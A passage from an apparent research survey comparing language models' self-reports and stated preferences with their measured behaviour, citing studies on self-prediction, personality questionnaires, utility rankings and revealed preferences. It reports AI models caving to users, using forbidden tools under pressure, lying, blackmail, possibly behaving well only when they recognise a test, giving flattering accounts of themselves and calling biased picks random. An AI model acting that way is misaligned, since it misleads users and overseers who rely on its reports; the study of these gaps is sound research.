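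The network that answers with an adapter attached also differs from the one the developer releases. This avoids the fixed-point problem, because the developer can remove the adapter and leave the model as it was. But it makes it harder to say that the released model has described itself. The self-predictions in the experiment by Binder and colleagues can more plausibly be called testimony, because the same weights produce the prediction and the reply.

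To validate an adapter, a tester needs to measure its error rates on models with known behaviours, including models fine-tuned in ways not covered by the adapter's training. The tester also needs more than one harmless model to estimate well how often the adapter reports a behaviour that isn't there. Even if the error rates are low, the tester should treat each report as a hypothesis and test it with many kinds of prompt, since the report may give the wrong trigger.

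To count as testimony, a report should also be self-specific, and it should change when the trait changes, without new training on reports. Otherwise, a trained report could be a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same possibility about the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to use random weights. GPT-4o's predictions partly passed this test when its replies changed, but only for simple properties of short replies. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a new adapter at each stage of the French-switching model's training, so their result supports using an adapter as an instrument but can't show whether an existing adapter's reports would stay accurate after the model changes.

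## Self-descriptions of deployed models compared with their behaviour

A huge mixture of text, example conversations and rewards shapes a released model's traits. Unlike with a planted behaviour, nobody knows in advance what an accurate self-report would contain, so researchers measure how the model behaves and compare the results with its self-descriptions.

Blandfort and Pawar compared the self-descriptions of nine models from six companies with the models' measured behaviour. They counted three of the models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, which gives twelve entries. They used nine evaluations to measure how often each entry did things such as lie under pressure or favour one demographic group in a loan decision. When they asked the models directly for these rates, the answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates.

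### One subject in a sycophancy test

One of the evaluations measures sycophancy, here meaning how often a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. It uses multiple-choice exam questions, 20 in each of 57 subjects. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B answers 15 of the 20 physics questions correctly. After each correct answer, the user insists that a different option is right, and Llama gives up its answer 6 times. Its sycophancy rate for physics is then 6 out of 15, or 40%.

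Blandfort and Pawar then ask models to predict their own behaviour. For the direct question, they describe the situation and ask the model in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer. As a control, they ask the same about a capable AI assistant. Llama answered 0% to both in the case they use as an illustration. In a more generous version, they show Llama each exam question with the user's objection, ask it to predict what it would do, and average its predictions for the subject.

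They repeated this for 23 subjects they had not used when choosing the prompt wording, and correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. When asked directly, Llama predicted 0% for every subject, which doesn't distinguish between subjects and so counts as a correlation of zero. When Llama was shown the exam questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. The average of the other models' measured rates, which doesn't use Llama's answers about itself, had a correlation of 0.37.

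Even a very high correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour would not have demonstrated self-knowledge. Suppose a model abandons 60% of its correct answers in law, 40% in physics and 10% in geography, but predicts 30%, 20% and 10%. The correlation is 0.99, although two of the three predictions are half the true rate. Suppose a second model abandons 50%, 30% and 20% in the same subjects. The first model's predictions correlate with the second model's behaviour at 0.98. The predictions help identify the subjects in which correct answers are more likely to be abandoned, but they track the second model's behaviour almost as closely as the first's.

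### How much there was to know

Measured rates contain chance error, which limits how well any prediction can match them. A rate of 40% based on 15 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the reliability of each set of rates, meaning how strongly two independent repeats of the measurement would correlate. The best correlation that a perfect predictor could expect, the noise ceiling, is then

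$$c = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

With a reliability of 0.64, a model that reported its true rates exactly would reach only about 0.8. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

Self-knowledge also has little room to show itself where models all behave alike. If *r*_pool is the correlation between one model's rates and the other models' average, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

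$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

With an *r*_pool of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, this share is 0.44. For accuracy on exam subjects it was only about 0.04, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so a failure of self-knowledge on this measure means little. The share was highest, about 0.97, in a test of whether an airline's booking agent breaks company policy when a customer pushes for it.

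The airline test is also a weak test of self-knowledge, because it has only seven scored conditions per model and a model asked to predict its behaviour is shown only the start of a long interaction. DiscrimEval is a better test. It measures how much a model's yes-or-no decisions about things like loans and parole depend on the applicant's age, race and gender. The model-specific share is 0.76, there are 33 conditions, and the model is shown everything it will base its decision on.

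### Asking about "capable AI agents" instead

The main results are averages over all the evaluations and models that the researchers could score.

| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

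The predictions were clearly better when the items were shown, but their median was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. The question about AI agents in general gave equally good predictions, with a difference of 0.03 in its favour and a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. On DiscrimEval, both questions gave 0.26.

Models also predicted their own behaviour better when the researchers showed them their measured rates on other conditions, reaching a correlation of 0.19. This gave them no advantage in predicting themselves, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records.

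Comparing the 0.35 in the table with the 0.24 overstates how badly models know themselves, because the 0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, while the 0.24 comes from single models. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against every other model's. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the others', a self-advantage of 0.02. The self-advantage looked larger on two evaluations in the data used to choose prompts, but not in the final test.

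This pairwise comparison matters because the question about AI agents in general is an imperfect control. A model that reads an exam question and an objection may work out how it would respond, then give that as its estimate for AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this. When they asked models to predict how well another named model would do on exam questions, the predictions fitted the answering model's own performance (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). So a model can draw on its own processing without treating the result as a fact about itself. But if this effect were strong, a model's answers should fit its own behaviour much better than they fit other models' behaviour, and in the final test they did not.

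A small amount of self-specific information may remain. After adjustment for the other models' average behaviour, predictions made with the items in view still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from DiscrimEval and the sycophancy test. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable. The remaining correlation isn't proof of self-knowledge, because the predictions could have captured general features of the items that the other models' average missed.

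Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of how AI assistants behave by training on text about assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test where the shared picture comes from.

### A more flattering answer about "you"

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower (95% interval 11 to 19), though the difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher, so they were not just choosing lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

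The table gives the average error of each answer when the models saw only a description. A negative number means the answer was too low.

| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | −8 points | +5 points |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more marks | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
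| Asserting something it doesn't believe | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

Models' more flattering answers about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their answers about other agents. For example, when asked about giving wrong answers that earn more marks, models were nearly right about themselves on average but far too pessimistic about other agents. Across all nine evaluations, the mean absolute error was 25 points for the question about "you" and 27 for the question about agents. When models were shown the evaluation items, the errors were 23 and 24 points. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question about agents, with the items shown, as the best calibrated. It has less overall bias, but its individual predictions were no more accurate than those from the question about "you".

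Part of the difference seems to come from how models interpret the question. A model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what "you" would do, but it estimates a frequency when asked about agents in general. In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the question to AI agents reduced this to 49%.

Models denied the bad behaviour more strongly when researchers described it more precisely. One Gemini model at first predicted that it would choose the better-paid wrong answer 75% of the time. After the researchers explained how they measured this behaviour, its prediction fell to zero.

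These denials could hide accurate self-knowledge. To test this, the researchers used a survey method that lets people admit to something indirectly. The model reads a list of behaviours and gives only the number it would do. Comparing its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of how often it admits to that behaviour. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10). The test found no sign that the models were withholding accurate knowledge of their rates, but it covered only the six smaller models and four evaluations.

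### Larger models

The three larger models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing sizes, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for these models than for the smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Before seeing the final results, Blandfort and Pawar had set 0.05 as the largest advantage they would treat as negligible, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage more than three times that size. Across the twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to have more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be due to chance.

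Where models' predictions of their own behaviour did improve, their predictions about other AI agents improved too. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation by 0.19 when it predicted its own behaviour from the items and by 0.28 when it predicted that of AI agents in general. It had become better at predicting how an assistant would respond to an item, but there was no sign that it had learned more about itself.

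### Ranking 25 models by their own account

Blandfort and Pawar ask whether a model knows which situations bring out a behaviour. Someone choosing between models might instead want to know which is the most cautious. If every model gives the same generic description of an assistant, their descriptions can't be used to rank them.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a questionnaire to test whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. Earlier researchers had given models human personality tests, so any mismatch with behaviour could have arisen because human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about habits that people often notice in assistants, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time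 in a new conversation.

He then used factor analysis, which groups items that tend to rise and fall together across models, and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was good by the usual standards, since items within a trait agreed closely and the same five traits appeared in both halves of the data.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Human raters from the pool of 151 rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how strongly the human ratings correlated with the models' self-ratings and with the ratings from the three language models.

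| Trait | Self-ratings and human ratings | Human ratings and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

Guardedness is the most informative case in which self-ratings failed to match human ratings. The human ratings had a reliability of .62, so a perfect self-rating could have correlated with them at about .79. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

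Verbosity may be an exception, but the interval for its correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (.12). If the self-ratings track anything, it is probably how much unrequested material readers notice.

The questionnaire's internal agreement depended on its format. Contreras used both statements like "I tend to..." and short scenarios in which a model chose what it would do. The two formats covered the same habits, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. A model may therefore fill in rating scales consistently without answering other questions about itself in the same way, let alone behaving that way.

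On responsiveness, the self-ratings agreed better with the language-model judges (.53) than with people (.18). The judges and the models may apply a similar standard for a good assistant, one that human readers don't use. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was barely significant and was only one of many possible comparisons. Still, a developer who checked self-reports only against a language-model judge could wrongly conclude that the self-reports were accurate.

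### Ratings that change with the question

Some developers ask models to rate how they are currently doing. These ratings describe a passing state rather than a lasting trait, but they have a similar accuracy problem. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings from 0 to 9 were only weakly related to the state measured inside the model just before the question. One reason, according to their later analysis, is that asking the question changes the state.

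One study followed eight models through 100 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn, it measured four states, including happiness and interest, from the model's internal activations. It then asked the model to rate those states in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not affect later turns. Over the ten turns, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the measured states fell.

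To isolate the effect of asking, Martorell and Bianchi compared the activations at the start of the model's rating with those at the start of its next ordinary reply. The measured state differed between the two by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply had just as large an effect, so the effect did not depend on the question being about feelings.

The ratings matched the model's state after the question had disturbed it better than its state beforehand. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the later state explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0% for the earlier state. Some of this difference may be circular, because the later measurement comes from the same step that produces the rating and could partly reflect the number the model is about to give.

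The ratings also did poorly at distinguishing one state from another, or the model from the user. A rating was more closely related to the state it was meant to measure than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The model's answers about how the user seemed were related to its self-ratings almost as strongly as its answers about how "the assistant" seemed. A rating of 7 for happiness could therefore reflect the general tone of the conversation. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers used a single wording for each state, so larger models or other questions could give different results.

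### Predicting the effect of an edit

It is easier to check whether a small change to a prompt would alter a model's answer than to check whether the model has a mood or personality trait. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark from questions about such changes. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer, 623, to a maths problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini did so in all 10. When shown both versions and asked whether the edit would change their answer, both models said no.

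Another example suggests that such errors can arise when a model predicts its own behaviour from what people usually do. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions, such as `max`, in code for measuring nested brackets. Its estimate was 92%, but only one of the five programs it wrote used any of them. Its explanation described `max` as the "idiomatic and most common choice", which is a reasonable claim about how people write Python. The researchers chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't indicate how common such errors are.

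The benchmark has nine kinds of task. They include predicting how often an edit will change an answer and picking the part of a prompt that matters most. A simple accuracy score would mislead, because a model whose answers change after only 5% of edits could score 95% by always saying "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual case:

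$$\text{skill} = \text{model's score} - \text{score of the best simple rule}$$

Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147. This is well below the highest achievable average, which is about 0.54 rather than the 1 that Zeng and colleagues give as the maximum. On the four tasks where the model predicts a proportion, for example, the score is one minus the squared error. Always predicting the average scores at least 0.75 on these tasks, so a perfect model could improve on that by at most 0.25. The 0.54 comes from applying the same reasoning to all nine tasks.

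The benchmark does not require a model to know itself better than other models do. To test for such an advantage, Zeng and colleagues trained models on these questions and had them predict one another's behaviour. A Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. When Qwen was compared with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, however, each model seemed to have an advantage in predicting itself on one task. A model's general skill at prediction therefore appears to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

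### Broad questions and narrow acts

Part of the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour could come from comparing general statements with specific acts. In 1977, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time. Someone's general view of the environment may be a poor predictor of whether she will recycle a bottle today, even if she describes that view accurately. A model's statement that it is cautious is similarly broad, while a test of caution examines its replies to particular requests.

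In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, narrowing the question by showing models the exact items raised the correlation between their self-descriptions and their behaviour from 0.03 to 0.37 for sycophancy and from 0.06 to 0.43 for exam accuracy. Telling the models more exactly how the researchers measured the behaviour, without showing them the items, did not improve the correlation.

The researchers also tested whether the broad answers were accurate about situations other than those in the original test. They had a language model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the smaller models behaved in them. The broad answers fitted the new scenarios better than the original test on DiscrimEval (0.53 against 0.35), but worse for choosing better-paid wrong answers (−0.02 against 0.18) and for breaking airline policy (−0.14 against 0.47). A mismatch in scope may therefore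 explain some of the error on DiscrimEval, but it isn't a general explanation.

Across all the evaluations and models, behaviour in the new scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original test. A model can thus show a behaviour at quite different rates in two sets of situations that fit the same description, so there may be no single rate for a broad self-description to match. Some of the difference could come from the new scenarios themselves, which tended to bring out the behaviour less strongly than the originals.

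Ajzen and Fishbein's principle also suggests that a broad attitude should predict the average of many acts better than any single act. Contreras used averages, usually of dozens of ratings per model, and still found a correlation of only .09. But all the replies came from 20 requests, which may be too few to represent a model's general behaviour.

The breadth of the questions can't explain why the self-reports are not specific to the model giving them. Even when models saw the exact items, their answers about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves did. Zeng and colleagues matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely, down to the wording of the prompt, and models still made errors that a few trials would have exposed.

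### A denial that is true in the test

Every model's self-report was that it would never use a forbidden tool under pressure. This was accurate for GPT-5.5, which never used one in the test, but badly wrong for most of the others. Among the models that used such tools at least sometimes, the average rate was about 42%. The denial alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will use forbidden tools under pressure. The main correlations don't reflect GPT-5.5's accuracy, because its rate was always zero, which leaves nothing to rank.

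It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5's denial would hold outside the test. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the forbidden tools are conspicuous and that their method can't detect whether a model recognised the test. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the test could misbehave in ordinary use, where its denial would then be false. Contrived scenarios can also make a mostly accurate denial look false, because a model might misbehave only in the test's extreme situations and behave well in almost everything its users ask of it.

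None of these comparisons can establish what a model learned in training, because the researchers have no untrained copy or known trait to compare it with. When a self-report and a measurement disagree, the model may have an unreported trait, or the test may have brought out behaviour that is rare elsewhere. The method is also unsuited to finding unexpressed traits. Blandfort and Pawar's scoring would count an accurate self-report as an error if none of the nine evaluations brought out the tendency it described.

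## Stated preferences compared with choices

Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they do certain things, and the answers showed little knowledge of the actual rates. A question about which of two things a model prefers is easier to answer because it requires only a comparison. Researchers can ask a model thousands of such questions, combine the answers into a ranking, and check whether the ranking predicts what the model does.

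### Utilities for an owl, a hawk and a frog

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times whether it prefers an owl or a hawk, naming the owl first in half of the questions. To turn the answers into a ranking, the tester assumes that each animal has a utility *u* for the model, and that a larger gap in utility makes the answer more predictable. In the logistic form, also called the Bradley–Terry model,

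$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the softmax function with two candidates, using utilities as the scores. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%.

If the model picks the owl over the hawk 73 times in 100, the gap between their utilities is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If it also picks the hawk over a frog 73 times in 100, that gap is about 1 too. Setting the average to zero gives utilities of 1 for the owl, 0 for the hawk and −1 for the frog. The gap between the owl and the frog is then 2, so the formula predicts that the model will pick the owl over the frog 88% of the time. The tester can check this by asking the model to choose between the owl and the frog, a comparison that wasn't used in the calculation. If the model picked the owl about 88 times in 100, that would be evidence that a single ranking describes its answers. If it instead picked the frog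 73 times, it would prefer the owl to the hawk, the hawk to the frog and the frog to the owl, and the formula's best fit would give all three animals the same utility.

As with logits, adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the predictions, so a positive utility doesn't mean that the model likes the animal. *do llms have stable preferences* ranks tasks in this way, but includes an option to opt out and fixes its rating at zero. A positive rating then means that the model tends to choose the task over opting out. Some researchers use Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, which follow the same curve on a different scale, with one unit of utility equal to about 174 Elo points.

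### Seven models and 28 rankings

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The options were outcomes of four kinds: political policies, and saving a number of followers of a religion, members of an animal species or people of a nationality. They used a Thurstonian model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and held out 5% of the pairs. Averaged over the 28 rankings, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the models' answers on those pairs. The least accurate ranking predicted 88.9%.

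Some of those answers were easy to predict, because the models almost always preferred saving more lives of the same kind. But the utilities also predicted 92.1% of the answers about the policies, which involve no numbers of lives, so the models were applying fairly consistent standards.

Many of the rankings look sensible. All seven models ranked saving 60 humans at the top of the animal list, and Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving 60 cockroaches among its bottom three outcomes. Other rankings are disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe. Such a ranking would matter a great deal if it affected how models treat people.

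### Better essays for giraffes

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect behaviour by telling each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one prompt the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, such as saving 60 giraffes, and in a matching prompt it came from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

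The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. The table shows how often the first entry won in the remaining pairs, along with three comparisons that test whether the method can detect a change in quality.

| First prompt and second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome and dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort and no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
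| "World-class" writer and "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome and no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference, and no single combination of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The results with pleas for effort show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The results with harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore the promised consequence. They aren't evidence that the rankings matter, because the researchers chose the harmful outcomes without using any model's ranking, picking ones that training had probably taught all the models to oppose.

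The two outcomes also seem to have been far enough apart in utility, since pairs with a larger gap were no more likely to produce a win for the preferred outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either.

The pleas for effort are an imperfect comparison because, unlike the promised outcomes, they are instructions. Models that received a plea wrote more, adding about 66 words to an incident report, and the judges tended to favour longer entries. A promise to save giraffes gives a model no hint that it should write more. The experiment is good evidence that these outcomes don't work as rewards, at least in competitions like this one, but it can't exclude an effect of two or three percentage points. Cost also kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the most capable models available.

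### Ranking without wanting

A consistent ranking need not reflect anything a model wants. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to put possible donation recipients in alphabetical order, to check that they could follow ranking instructions. The models did this almost perfectly. If a tester asked a model which of two animals comes first in the alphabet, utilities fitted to its answers would predict them extremely well, but nobody would expect the model to write a better essay to save the animal that comes first.

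High accuracy on held-out pairs shows that the model applies the same standard across questions, but that standard may not influence anything else the model does. People write a great deal about which outcomes are better, so a model can learn to compare outcomes by learning to predict text. Training rewards a good essay whether or not any giraffes depend on it, so there is no obvious reason why a model would learn to write better when they do.

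Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their result supports this for the quality of a model's writing. It is less reassuring about a model that helps an aid agency choose which country to fund, because that task requires the same comparison as the questions used to produce the ranking.

### Donation advice and a random pick

Slama and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed models which of two donation recipients they preferred, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible recipients. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, and the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the model's own ranking. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation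 was 0.80 to 0.91.

The advice may match so well because the donation question nearly repeats the preference question. The user also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the models to give their own opinions. But a real user might ask the same thing, and the answer would reflect preferences that the user doesn't know about.

The models' refusals are less obviously a repeat of the first question. All five models more often refused to advise when the pair included recipients they ranked low (0.57 to 0.83). In three models, the reasons they gave for refusing also varied with the ranking. These models called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals for the highest-ranked quarter of recipients, compared with 51–61% for the lowest-ranked quarter.

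The models' ranking of recipients was a poor predictor of how well they worked. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

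Stated preferences can also affect a choice that is supposed to be random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick between two of the activities completely at random. The correlation between GPT-5.5's ratings and how often it picked each activity was 0.82. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could read a clock to six decimal places, which would have been enough to make a fair pick. Models often read the clock first and then decided what the number meant. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and a nightclub at 20.5. In one run it let an even number stand for the mountain, and in another it used a rule under which an even number would have meant the nightclub.

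The models usually told the friends that the pick was random, so their ratings were a better guide to their choices than their account of how they had chosen. The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user. Betley and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences usually explained its picks better than its ratings of what was good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

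An exploratory experiment in the same work comes closest to contradicting the essay result. Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.8. If the effect is real, these models try harder for outcomes they say they like. A preference may also influence a yes-or-no decision to retry after each failure more easily than it influences the quality of an essay.

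### How a forced choice can make a favourite

Zhou and Ackerman required their models to choose one of two outcomes. This can make a model appear to have a favourite when it would almost always say it had none. Suppose a model may answer "owl", "hawk" or "no preference", and gives these answers 3%, 1% and 96% of the time. If a tester removes the third option and the other two probabilities keep the same ratio, the model will say "owl" 75% of the time. The fitted gap in utility is ln 3, or about 1.1, slightly more than the gap between the owl and the hawk in the first example. At temperature zero the model would say "owl" every time, and the gap would look larger still.

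Such a ranking can be perfectly consistent. If the model settles every tie by naming the animal that appears more often in its training text, its answers will never form a cycle, and the fitted utilities will predict its choices between new pairs very well. Zhou and Ackerman asked each question in both orders, which guards against a model that always picks the first option, but not against a tie-break like this. Their 94.4% is compatible with both strong preferences and weak but consistent leanings.

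*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) measured how much the permitted answers affect the results. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflict and ranked the values again by the models' choices. Some versions required the models to pick a side, while others also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The researchers left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

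| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Varies widely between models |
| May be neutral | Must pick a side | Higher for most models |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation between its stated preferences and its forced choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The neutral answers removed comparisons in which the model had a weak preference or none, so the remaining answers predicted its choices better. The improvement therefore applies to preferences a model states when it could have answered neutrally, and doesn't make its answers more reliable when it has no neutral option.

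The correlation fell when models could also stay neutral on the dilemmas, but this fall is harder to interpret. If a model stays neutral in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 are left to rank 16 values, and those may be unusual cases. Mistral models with 8 billion parameters were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. With so few choices left, there may have been no stable ranking to compare, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the models act against their values.

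### Missed diagnoses and shared money

Some researchers infer from decisions the preferences that would explain them, called revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical diagnosis. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

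Leaving out the option to defer, suppose a missed case costs *r* times as much as a false alarm. At probability *p*, ruling the disease out has an expected cost of *pr* and diagnosing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Diagnosing is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

A model that rates a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the probability of the condition is above about 17%. If it diagnoses only when the probability reaches 50%, its decisions imply that the two errors are equally bad, which contradicts its stated rating.

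Yamin and colleagues fitted these costs with a version of the logistic model and compared them with the costs the models stated. They tested GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but all the models struggled to state costs that matched those decisions. The models also struggled to adopt costs that a user specified.

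This method still depends on one self-report, the probability. If a model reports 20% for patients whom it treats as having a 50% chance of being ill, the calculation gives a cost ratio of 4 when the true ratio is 1. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probability and found that their results did not change significantly.

A decision can also be a poor guide to a preference because the model chose badly. In a public goods game, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. A model that contributes little may not care about the other players, or it may care but consider only the current round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and flaws in decision-making together. Its method gives weights to a player's own payoff, other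 players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and has separate parameters for short-sightedness, random slips and a habit of repeating the last move.

The researchers fitted this model to choices in three games and in 15 standard tests of preferences. The preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. So the choices in the games had something in common that the tests did not measure. Part of this could be a shared way of making decisions rather than shared preferences. The researchers also used prompts to give the players 24 different sets of priorities, so the results partly concern how language models act out assigned preferences.

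### Three readings of a gap

When a stated preference and a choice disagree, the statement may be wrong. This explanation is most convincing when the choices are consistent with one another but not with the statement. The diagnoses fit this description best, since they were fairly consistent and did not match the stated costs.

The stated preference may instead be accurate and the choice noisy or constrained. The logistic formula divides the gap in utility by the noise. If the model that prefers owls to frogs by 2 units becomes four times as noisy, the effective gap is 0.5, and it picks the owl only 62% of the time. A preference of 0.5 units with the original noise would give the same rate, so we can't tell from choices between those two animals whether the preference is weak or the choices are noisy. But this kind of noise only moves the rate towards 50%, never past it, so it can't explain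 a model that reliably chooses the option it says it likes less.

A constraint can hide a preference without removing it. When GPT-5.5 could flip a fair coin to pick the friends' activity, the correlation between its picks and its ratings fell to 0.14. A tester who saw only those picks would have found little sign of a preference that was clear without the coin. Slama and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training models to be helpful may constrain them similarly by making them try to answer well regardless of who benefits.

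The remaining possibility is that the model has no settled preference to report. Mahajan and colleagues found high rates of neutral answers, which support this for many comparisons of values, although a trained habit of sounding balanced could also produce them. They also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. If the models had firm priorities but failed to apply them, a reminder should have helped more often.

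The readings can all be true of one model in different tasks. One of the models that Slama and colleagues tested more often refused to give donation advice for recipients it ranked low, but more often refused the reading questions for recipients it ranked high (a correlation of −0.54). Noise can't produce that reversal, and the donation advice suggests that the ranking was not simply wrong. Either something about the reading task counteracted the preference, or the model's preference depends on the task.

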